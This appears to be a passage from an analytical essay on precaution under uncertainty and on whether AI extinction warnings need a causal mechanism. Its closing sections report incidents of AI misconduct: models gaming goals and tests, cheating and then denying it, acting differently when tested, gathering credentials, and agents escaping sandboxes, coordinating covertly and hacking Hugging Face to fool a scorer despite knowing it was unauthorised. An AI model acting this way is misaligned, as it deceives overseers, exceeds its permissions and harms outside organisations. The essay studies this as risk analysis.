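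Suppose a new industrial solvent might be poisoning a fishery, which would do $50 billion in damage (these figures are invented). Monitoring the water would cost $20 million and reveal any harm in time to prevent half of it. A six-month pause in sales would cost $500 million. If the solvent is dangerous, tests during the pause would have an even chance of showing it, and the company would then withdraw the solvent. A permanent ban would prevent all the damage but give up $20 billion in benefits.

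| Precaution | Cost | Average loss averted if the danger is real | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $20 million | $25 billion | 0.08% |
| Six-month pause | $500 million | $25 billion | 2% |
| Permanent ban | $20 billion | $50 billion | 40% |

Monitoring is worthwhile at odds of about one in 1,250, so a Level 1 warning, which names only a hazard and a harm, could justify it if it also specifies what to measure. A six-month pause requires a higher probability and a test short enough to finish before the pause ends, because otherwise the pause only delays the damage. The ban requires good reason to think the danger is about as likely as not, which usually means support for each link and some idea of the size of the harm.

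The ban is hard to justify here because the solvent is valuable. If giving it up cost only $500 million, the break-even probability would fall to 1%. A Level 2 warning may therefore be enough to justify a lasting ban on mirror bacteria, since people would lose little by not making them, but the same level of evidence would be a weak reason to ban a major industry.

American officials made a rough comparison of this kind in 1976, when they proposed to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu for $135 million. According to Hansen and Tickner, the 1968 flu pandemic had killed 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination averted only half of a similar financial loss, it would break even if the probability of a pandemic was about 7%. The programme was defensible given what scientists believed at the time.

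But one member of the advisory committee suggested a cheaper precaution, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Others thought distribution would then take too long. In 1957, only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before massive outbreaks began. The authorities vaccinated 40 million people, then stopped the programme after reports that a rare nerve disease was more common among those vaccinated. Including lawsuits, the programme cost roughly $225 million, besides the deaths and injuries. The officials had good reasons to make a vaccine, but much weaker reasons to inject it straight away.

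The rule also needs adjusting when some choices are irreversible and people expect to learn more. Economists add an "option value" to choices that can be undone, because these let people use what they learn later. For example, a forest left standing can still be felled next year. Option value favours a pause over a permanent ban, but it can also favour acting early, because CFCs and carbon dioxide stay in the air long after emissions stop.

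Often nobody can estimate p at all. For these cases, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes choosing the option with the best worst case, under strict conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists them: probabilities are unavailable or very unreliable, people care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, the other options could end unacceptably, and the feared outcomes are realistic. Mirror bacteria seem to meet these conditions, but altered flu viruses fit them less well, because supporters of the research say that stopping it could also end in a pandemic.

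### Can a bare possibility justify anything?

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should act before they have proof. It has many versions, and the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three-part structure in all of them, as Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. The damage condition specifies what kind of harm matters, the knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and the remedy is what they should do if both conditions are met. In the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, for example, the damage included a rise in cancer, the knowledge was a possible path to harm, and the remedy was a pause.

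Manson mainly criticizes a version of the precautionary principle that he calls the catastrophe principle, which requires precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. One reply to Pascal is that God might punish people who believe out of self-interest. In the same way, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. Stopping the flu experiments might leave the world helpless against a natural pandemic, so the catastrophe principle both requires and forbids stopping them.

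An obvious reply is to demand more than possibility. David Resnik, another philosopher, would act only on serious threats that are also plausible, meaning that there are scientific arguments for them. Turner and Hartzell point out that this leaves open how much evidence is enough. Manson's objection returns if the bar is too low, and if it is too high, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain dangers it was meant to address.

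Daniel Steel would let the amount of knowledge required before acting vary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his version of the precautionary principle starts from the rule that people should not put off dealing with a serious threat just because they are unsure about it. The harm, the knowledge and the precaution must then be proportional to one another, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the principle must not also recommend against the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that meets the consistency requirement. In practice, people first set a safety target and then look for the weakest knowledge requirement that still gives consistent advice.

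In the flu dispute, if a merely possible harm were enough to justify precaution, the principle would support both stopping the experiments and continuing them. If the knowledge condition instead requires independent support for nearly every link, the path from an infected worker to a pandemic comes close to meeting it. The path from cancelled experiments to a worse natural pandemic does not, because nobody has ever used such experiments to identify a pandemic strain in advance. The principle then supports only precautions against the experiments. Efficiency would support safer laboratories or other methods over a ban if they met the target with fewer drawbacks.

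Steel's method prevents anyone from applying a low standard of evidence to the dangers of a technology and a high one to the dangers of restricting it. It still requires judgment, because somebody must choose the safety target, and people who disagree about flu research would probably choose different ones.

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that draws its conclusion from what merely can happen. People can invent these without limit, since almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war, but some are sound. If a visitor to an arms factory points a newly made pistol at their own head for fun, "it can be loaded" is a good reason not to pull the trigger, even with no evidence that it is, and the visitor would lose nothing by putting the pistol down.

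Hansson offers two tests for telling such arguments apart. The first, the test of alternative effects, is whether the same action could just as plausibly have an equally important effect in the opposite direction. Tiny flying robots might be used in attacks, but they might also provide intelligence that helps prevent a war. The second, the test of alternative causes, is whether the harm is just as plausible without the technology. Some critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but that could be true of almost any useful invention, so it is no particular reason to stop nanotechnology.

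A warning at Level 0 fails both tests, because any important new technology is powerful and unfamiliar, and its power might save lives as easily as take them. The warning about mirror bacteria does much better. The danger comes from their reversed molecules, which ordinary bacteria do not have, and nobody has described a comparable catastrophe that only mirror bacteria could prevent. The path to harm is still partly guesswork, but it gives a reason to worry about this organism more than about the alternatives. That may be enough mechanism to justify a precaution that sacrifices little, but one that sacrifices a lot also requires evidence that the path is likely.

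## The demand for a mechanism in the AI debate, and the replies

Some precautions against AI would involve little sacrifice, such as making companies report accidents, while others would mean giving up a great deal, such as stopping work on more capable systems. Critics of the second kind say that nobody has explained well enough how AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who take the danger seriously have several replies, some much better than others.

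### Cowen's request for a model

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen said on the podcast *EconTalk* that he had asked many well-informed people whether there was "any actual mathematical model" of how AI was supposed to end the world. As far as he could tell, nobody had produced one in about 20 years of serious discussion. With COVID and climate change, he said, anyone can judge the models and compare them with data. The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that no idea should be dismissed, and that he was inviting worried people to join "the discourse of science".

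That year the computer scientist Nello Cristianini argued that extinction is a specific event, so it needs a specific explanation. Cristianini was asking only for a possible causal path (Level 2), whereas Cowen wanted something close to a quantified model that predicts observations (Level 4).

Extinction needs more explanation than most harms, because most disasters stop well short of it. An account of how AI could black out a country or help somebody start an epidemic doesn't explain why nobody would survive. Earlier warnings also give the critics some support. People worked through the proposed mechanisms for atmospheric ignition and for cancer from recombinant bacteria and found that they would not work, which nobody could have discovered if the warnings had not included any steps.

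Cowen's request is hard to reconcile with a post of his that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). In that post, Cowen says that no one foresaw what printing or fossil fuels would bring, and that no one can foresee the long-term results of AI either. If so, nobody could build a credible model of the outcome, whether it is extinction or prosperity. The lack of a model would then mainly reflect how hard the subject is, and would be very little evidence about how dangerous AI is.

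### Probabilities without a method

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complain instead that people quote probabilities of extinction without any sound way to calculate them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider how a forecaster might persuade a sceptic to accept such a figure.

A forecaster can't estimate the risk from AI by counting similar past cases, the way an insurer uses the records of similar drivers, because there are no similar cases. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't infer from these whether anyone will build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) or lose control of it.

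The forecaster could also deduce the probability from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know roughly how their frequency falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often a catastrophic one will occur, although nobody has seen one. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The future of AI depends on technical progress and on governments, and there is no comparable theory of either.

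The remaining option is to rely on personal judgment. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and forecasters with good track records spent months trying to persuade one another, then estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| | Lower quarter below | Median | Upper quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

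According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the written reasons for these figures contained no quantitative models, only speculation that anyone might come up with. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

They overstate how hard it is to expose a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. They calculate that it might take a hundred million forecasts, and call the error "simply empirically undetectable". But in their calculation two forecasters judge different sets of events, few of them rare. Suppose instead that someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. On that person's figures, about three of them should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. When none does, the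 exaggeration is fairly obvious. Their more basic objection still holds, because skill at judging other rare events might not carry over to the risk from AI.

Even estimates that differ this much can sometimes settle a decision. For the invented solvent, the break-even probabilities were 0.08% for monitoring, 2% for a pause and 40% for a ban. Two groups with median estimates of 0.38% and 3% would both support monitoring and reject the ban, and would disagree only about the pause. Their agreement is weak support for those choices if both groups are wrong in the same direction, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect.

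Their argument is partly about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, they say, and should not act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that do some good on balance even if the risk from AI is negligible. This rule is sensible when a precaution imposes a heavy burden that falls mostly on some people, as with a ban on publishing powerful AI models for anyone to use. Taken strictly, though, it would also exclude precautions that impose little burden. A ban on mirror bacteria would do no good if the danger from them were negligible, but it may still be worth having.

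### What 81 papers left out

Numbers are easier to attack than the stories behind them. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) examines the assumptions in those stories, using 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI selected from a search of two academic databases in September 2024.

Almost none of the papers discussed what AI needs to develop, such as investment, chips, data centres and favourable political conditions. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply keep growing. Many shifted from discussing AI to discussing "artificial general intelligence", which they rarely defined, and then to conscious machines, without evidence that a machine could be conscious. Bareis and colleagues also argue that precise probabilities make guesses look objective.

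The missing conditions matter because they come early in the path. If a shortage of chips or electricity kept AI from becoming much more capable, every later step that requires a far more capable AI would fail too. The confusion about consciousness matters less, since a program can beat people at chess without being conscious. The review is also better evidence about academic papers than about the strongest case anyone has made, because it left out blogs, books and commentaries. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that earlier reviewers found these sources dominated the debate.

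### Worrying most about what is hardest to study

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the vagueness follows a pattern, which he calls "regression to the inscrutable". He criticizes effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Pierson and Gibert's *#18 David Thorstad* (2025) quotes his claim that effective altruists "place increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks".

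Thorstad said that asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war had each seemed a possible cause of extinction until people looked at them closely. He thinks pandemics probably belong on that list too, and could name only one mammal species that disease is known to have wiped out, a rat on a single island. That leaves future technologies, including AI, about which there is much less evidence. He compares people who warn about these technologies to the boy who cried wolf.

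Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, describes the same pattern in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* but thinks it can be rational. Suppose you hear about a few possible causes of extinction and give each a 10% chance of being a major danger. If you came to understand one of them clearly, there would be a 90% chance that you would worry about it less. But climate change is much easier to study than misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend. Climate researchers can work with well-defined quantities, past changes in temperature and models that have been tested. People who study AI risk rely on rough analogies, loose concepts such as "intelligence", and the behaviour of systems that may be very unlike later ones. So your worry about climate change will probably fall while your worry about AI stays the same.

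Garfinkel illustrates this with two slot machines, each of which either always pays out or never does. Each has a 10% chance of being a paying machine. You can look up the first one's model number, and you will probably find that it never pays. The second has no markings, so its chance stays at 10%, and it is now the better bet. Expecting to be disappointed later is no reason to lower the figure today, because the 10% already allows for that:

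0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 100% = 10%

So a person can coherently think that AI will probably be a minor danger and still worry about it more than about anything else.

Thorstad agrees that if the risk of extinction this century is high, it must come from something hard to study. But he sees no independent reason to think it is high, so each cause ruled out should lower the estimate of the total risk. Garfinkel's machines are unrelated, whereas alarms about extinction may come from the same habits of thought.

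To get a sense of how much this matters, suppose a friend recommended all the slot machines. There is a 50% chance that the friend knows something, in which case one recommended machine in five pays. Otherwise none do. Each machine therefore starts with a 10% chance of paying. After five duds, the chance that the friend knows anything drops to about 25%, and the sixth machine's chance of paying drops to about 5%. False alarms should likewise lower the estimate for AI if they came from similar reasoning, but by much less than investigation lowered the estimates for the investigated dangers themselves.

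The reasoning about asteroids has little in common with the reasoning about AI, but the reasoning about grey goo is closer. Thorstad recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky once thought self-replicating nanomachines would kill everyone unless somebody built a superintelligence first, founded an institute to build one, and later decided that superintelligence itself would kill everyone. Pierson and Gibert pointed out that effective altruists had also warned about pandemics before COVID. Thorstad replied that those warnings were about pandemics that could end humanity, and that COVID was not evidence for them.

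A reader of Garfinkel's post objected that 10% is far too high a starting probability for "hm, maybe this could kill everyone". If inspection would reduce the risk to 1% for 99 out of 100 such ideas and show the other to be certain, the starting probability should be about 2%. Garfinkel answered that he meant only the handful of dangers that many experts had taken seriously, and that something like the collapse of honeybees should start below 1%. He added that some people seem to start near 50% on AI and want evidence to lower their estimate, while others, including him, start low and want evidence to raise it. Because there is so little evidence, both groups tend to stay near their starting estimates.

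### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and others often answer the demand for a mechanism with an analogy to chess. If you play a much stronger opponent, you can be almost sure you will lose, but you can't predict their moves, because you would have to play as well as they do. They argue that people can likewise expect to lose a conflict with a far more intelligent AI without knowing how it would win.

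The argument works very well for chess. Players have ratings, and if the stronger player's rating is higher by *d* points, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 0.91, and a player with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 0.99. People have tested this Level 4 model on an enormous number of games, and it includes no information about individual moves. A warning can therefore be precise and well supported without a step-by-step story, and a critic who insists on every step is asking for too much.

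But the formula works only because the players want opposite results, start with equal forces and are playing a game in which skill matters. A grandmaster who starts with just a king and pawns will lose to a competent amateur, and a careful child can draw with any computer at noughts and crosses. Someone who applies the chess argument to AI still has to explain why an AI would work against people, how it would get the resources to do so, and why intelligence would decide the contest. These explanations are also parts of a mechanism, though far more general than specific moves, and people can look for evidence on each.

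The physicist Michael Nielsen observes in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that any route to extinction that people can describe in detail is, by definition, one that doesn't require superhuman intelligence. A detailed story may therefore leave out the routes that a superintelligence would find. Nielsen adds that people can still work out some limits in advance, since even a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics. The physicists who ruled out atmospheric ignition relied on such a limit.

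Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), was asked in 2021 why so few people had written concrete stories about how AI leads to catastrophe. One reason he gave was that "anything concrete is almost certainly wrong", so writers either stay vague or publish something that a reader with the right background can see is mistaken, which is demoralising. He also said that the stories take a long time to write, and that many of the people most interested in the future expect AI to improve so suddenly that there isn't much of a story to tell.

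Christiano is right that a long story will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, since each added step makes the whole story less likely. That is a better reason to tolerate errors in a story than to decline to give one. Molina and Rowland's warning was useful despite its mistakes, and a mistaken story about AI could be too if its author separates the steps shared by many routes to harm from those included only to complete the story.

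### Uncertainty is not safety

Alexander accuses Cowen of arguing that AI will be fine because nobody knows what it will do. Suppose astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody knows what the aliens want or has a model of how they would kill us, but hardly anyone would conclude there was nothing to worry about.

Alexander considers three ways to rescue Cowen's argument and objects to each. The first is that major inventions hardly ever kill everyone, so AI probably won't. Alexander replies that, on his count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests the opposite, and Cowen gives no reason to prefer one comparison to the other. The second is that extinction is unlikely because it is only one of many possible outcomes. By that reasoning, anyone could make extinction less likely by thinking up more outcomes,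 such as aliens bringing us gingerbread. The third is that people should treat a risk as zero until somebody proves the danger is real. Alexander recalls experts saying early in the COVID outbreak that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

These replies are good, but ignorance is no better as evidence of danger than of safety. Alexander says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. That rule can't work for the starship, because the aliens might kill us, trade with us or fly past, and these can't each have a 50% chance. Alexander's own 33% estimate for extinction from AI needs an argument as much as Cowen's "distant possibility" does.

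The starship frightens us partly because it is plainly there and its builders can travel between stars, not only because we know little about it. A reader of Garfinkel's post similarly argued that good evidence that AI will become more powerful than people is enough to be very worrying, even without much evidence about what it would then do. This is close to a Level 0 warning, which is alarm at power alone, but it is slightly better because an AI, unlike a power station, might have aims of its own.

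### When the details are dangerous

Describing a complete mechanism might also help somebody cause the harm. Nielsen argues that the most direct way to prove that extinction is possible would be to describe exactly how to cause it. Working instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would convince every sceptic, but they would also be a disaster. When an investor complained that pessimists never describe convincingly how things will go wrong, Nielsen sympathised but thought the vagueness was something "to celebrate and preserve".

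This is a good reason to keep parts of the path private, but not all of it. Publishing instructions for a weapon is dangerous, but explaining why training might give an AI harmful aims generally isn't, and it would answer much of what critics ask.

A secret claim can still be checked. The 1946 report on atmospheric ignition was secret, but laboratory measurements still tested its assumptions. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that when he asked effective altruists for a detailed argument that a pandemic could end humanity, they said the details were too dangerous to share. He said he asked a senior effective altruist why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no reply. It seems fair to ask anyone who withholds a mechanism who else has examined it.

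### What a model would have to contain

Perhaps nobody can build the model Cowen wants with current methods. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) explores this possibility by examining what such a model would need.

They start with an example in which Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it is pointing at where the Moon is now, the Moon will move, and the rocket is too slow to get there first. Alice and Bob don't need an accurate model of the flight to check this argument, but any useful model must represent the directions of the rocket and the Moon, let the Moon move, and give the length of the journey. A model that fails any of these conditions, such as one with a stationary Moon, can be rejected at once, however precise it is. A model that meets them all may still be a bad one, perhaps because it leaves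 out the Moon's width.

Kovarik and colleagues then do the same for a hypothesis about AI. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their "extinction-level" version is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. The argument they examine for it has four premises:

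1. People cannot fully specify what they value, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are very hard to define in physical terms.
2. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can take apart almost anything for resources.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. The AI might also get rid of people to stop them objecting.
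4. Restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful AI, because the world offers too many ways round them.

They illustrate the last premise with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person outside to act for it, build a second robot without those orders, rub out the chalk, or find a trick its designers never imagined.

Each premise tells us something that a model must include.

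| Premise | What the model needs | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Values are hard to specify | Human concepts that are not built in as basic parts | A world with two buttons, "help" and "harm" |
| Wrong goals lead to disruption | Surroundings that the AI can change or dismantle almost completely | A virtual conference venue full of fixed objects |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone | An outcome that represents extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst result is a crash |
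| Restrictions fail | Other agents who react, or self-copying, or restrictions that are part of the world, or surprises for the designer | A model of the Earth inside the game *Minecraft* |

There are two more general conditions. Whoever chooses the model must be trying to represent reality. For a rigorous result, experts must also be able to find strategies for the AI that they can prove are optimal or nearly so. The real world meets every condition except the last. Some kinds of poker meet that one, but no outcome in poker represents extinction. Each condition seems to make a model more complicated, so a model that met them all might be too complicated to solve.

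The risk is hard to test by experiment, because a direct test would risk extinction and even indirect tests might require building more powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current science might be unable to detect the process behind the risk, whether or not the risk is real.

If they are right, the lack of a model is very weak evidence of safety. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If it is real, you think there is a 5% chance that somebody would have produced a convincing model by now, and if it is not, nobody could have. Learning that there is no model should lower your estimate only to about 9.5%. If a convincing model were easier to build, so that somebody would have had a 50% chance of producing one if the danger were real, your estimate should fall to about 5%. The strength of Cowen's complaint therefore depends on how feasible it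 is to build the model he wants. By the same reasoning, the lack of a proof that AI is safe is weak evidence of danger if such a proof would be just as hard to produce.

Their conclusion is tentative. They have not proved that no manageable model could meet the conditions, and simple models can be surprisingly informative, as Manabe and Wetherald's model of a single column of air was. The hypothesis also concerns an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal, which may be impossible, so even if it were proved, we would not know what a real system would do.

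Kovarik and colleagues also allow that researchers might split the question into parts and study each with a simpler model. Level 3 requires separate support for each link, and critics could reasonably ask for that instead of a single model of the whole catastrophe.

### Attempts to build one anyway

One reader of the forum post about Cowen's challenge responded with a small simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly worse once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The reader sent it to Cowen and reported that Cowen agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence". The simulation probably fails the first of Kovarik and colleagues' conditions, because it represents alignment only as a quantity that goes up and down. Another reader thought that any mathematics at this stage would give a false impression of knowledge that nobody has.

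"A model-based approach to AI existential risk" (2023) turned an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith into an interactive model. Carlsmith had divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, estimated the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiplied them to get about 5%. Readers could enter their own probabilities and see how the result changed. This helps people find which step they disagree about, but the probabilities are still personal judgments, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

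*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, is far more concrete. It is a story, with dates, in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build a superintelligence. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. It also gives numerical forecasts for some steps, including when AI would match the best human programmers.

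In June 2025 a physicist who writes as "titotal" published a long criticism of the model behind that date. One version of the model tracked the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. It assumed that this length would keep doubling and that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then all the doublings together take:

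*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = *T* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*T*

If the length of tasks AI can do first doubles in four and a half months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. AI would then pass any level within four years, even if today's systems could only do tasks that take a person a fraction of a second. The forecast date therefore depends heavily on the assumed acceleration and little on what AI can already do. Titotal argued that there was little evidence for the acceleration. The forecasters defended it as plausible, accepted some of the other criticisms, and later replaced the model with one that gave later dates.

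This was roughly the kind of exchange Cowen had asked for. The forecasters published their assumptions, and an outsider found the one that mattered most. But the disputed model predicts only when AI will reach a certain level of ability. The case for the later steps, in which AI turns against people and defeats them, was made mostly in words.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes the whole subject as still at the "toy model stage". He compares it with climate science in the days of Arrhenius and Ångström, who reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Nielsen thinks people disagree about AI largely because they need different amounts of evidence before they worry. He also sees an important difference from climate, in that a superintelligence might do something decisive that no human could have predicted.

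The comparison doesn't favour either side, since nobody in 1900 could have told from the models alone that Arrhenius was closer to the truth. Long before scientists had a full model of the climate, they made progress by measuring separate links in the causal chain, such as whether carbon dioxide was building up in the air. The nearest equivalent for AI is testing single links on existing systems, such as whether a model will deceive the people who train it.

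## What AI threat models specify, and how they have fared so far

People warned about intelligent machines long before any system existed on which to test a link. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought somebody would probably build one before 2000.

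Good explained how a machine could become enormously powerful but said little about how that power would lead to harm, so his paper was a Level 1 warning. Two later writers explained part of that second step. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself, improve itself and gather resources, because doing so would help it achieve that goal. Even a chess-playing robot, he argued, might break into other computers to copy itself.

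In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom added that an AI might follow its instructions literally, with disastrous results, such as paralysing people's faces into permanent smiles when told to make them smile. He also argued that an AI with bad aims would have reason to behave well while people could still correct it, and to stop behaving well once it was strong enough to resist. Both warnings were at Level 2.

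| Warning | What people have observed since | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | AI companies use AI agents in their own research, though people still direct it | The date, and most of the path to harm |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Some agents have collected passwords and computer access of general use | They did so partly to help other agents |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Models exploit flaws in the goals people set, and can behave differently in tests | Models learned from human writing before anyone trained them as assistants |

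The evidence about badly specified goals is the strongest. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) cites a collection of more than 70 cases in which AI systems met the wording of a goal but not its purpose. In one, OpenAI rewarded a program for hitting targets along the course in a boat-racing video game. The program learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race.

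More capable models still do this. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. One test was impossible because of a mistake in its set-up. AISI says a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which triggered a security alert but did no damage.

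There is some evidence for Omohundro's argument, though less. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a break-in by AI agents at OpenAI in July 2026, during which some of the agents dropped their own tasks and pursued access and passwords that might be useful to the whole group. On Bostrom's argument about pretence, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes that models can change their behaviour depending on the context, which complicates safety testing. A model with bad aims would need this ability to hide them, but a model that behaves better in tests is not necessarily waiting for a chance to seize power.

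None of the three writers described training a system on a vast amount of human writing, which became the main route to general-purpose AI. Bostrom worried that a machine might understand what its makers meant only after it had acquired some other goal. Today's models first learn a great deal about what people mean, which makes them much easier to instruct, though an AI can still break a rule it understands. Learning from text also led to models that reason in words people can read, and investigators have used this written reasoning to find out why agents broke the rules.

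The catastrophes that Omohundro and Bostrom feared have not happened, so the verdict on both warnings is "open".

### Help for novices with biological weapons

More recent threat models concern systems that already exist, which makes them easier to test. Many accounts of these dangers are still vague, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* complained in 2025, so it helps to write out the steps. For biological weapons they are roughly these:

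1. Somebody with little training wants to kill a great many people.
2. An AI model gives them expert advice, despite its safeguards.
3. The advice lets them do laboratory work that would otherwise have defeated them.
4. They get hold of the materials and equipment without anyone stopping them.
5. They make and release something that causes mass death.

There is good evidence that models have enough knowledge to give such advice, since by 2025 the best of them outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The third step is the weakest, because much laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text.

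*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that step in a randomized trial. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory. About half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous answers turned off. The others had the internet but no AI. Neither group received training in laboratory techniques. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease, which together stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

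Four of the 77 people with AI finished all the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. More of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further before they got stuck. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

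The result is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn beginners into virologists, but the trial could have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the group without AI to finish, but only about 7% did. The trial therefore had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised that rate to about 12%. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so its success rates probably overstate how often a real attacker working alone would succeed.

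The trial's age is a bigger problem. The models available at the start, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology tools make fewer such mistakes and that people are getting better at using AI, and they caution against treating their result as a worst case. By December 2026 the trial's models were well over a year old, so we can infer little about how much help a beginner could get now, and the threat model stays at Level 2.

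Developers added safeguards without waiting for the trial. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing on the expert report of that name, notes that major companies did so for new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. That was a reasonable precaution, since the burden of filters is very small compared with the harm of an epidemic. However, only 3% of 375 specialised biological AI tools in a survey had any safeguards, so filtering chatbots blocks only one route to such help.

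### Agents that go outside their limits

An AI agent takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions. The worry is that an agent whose permitted way of doing a task is blocked will look for another way, get past the barriers around it and harm outsiders before anybody notices. In July 2026 two companies reported that this had happened.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that agents in its cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during similar tests. Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

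The causes were different. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had internet access by mistake, though the testers had told them they had none. The models had instructions to break into fictional targets but broke into real ones, and most of the time they believed these were part of the exercise. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that led to unauthorised access. It saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for most of what happened, but the oldest of the three models carried on attacking in all four of its runs after recognising that its target was real, whereas the newest one stopped.

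OpenAI's agents did much more to get out. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they found ways to leave one another messages. They also exploited software flaws to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents using the main message board and about 700 joining the attack on Hugging Face.

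The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve. They had found a way to work out the answers by cheating, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part.

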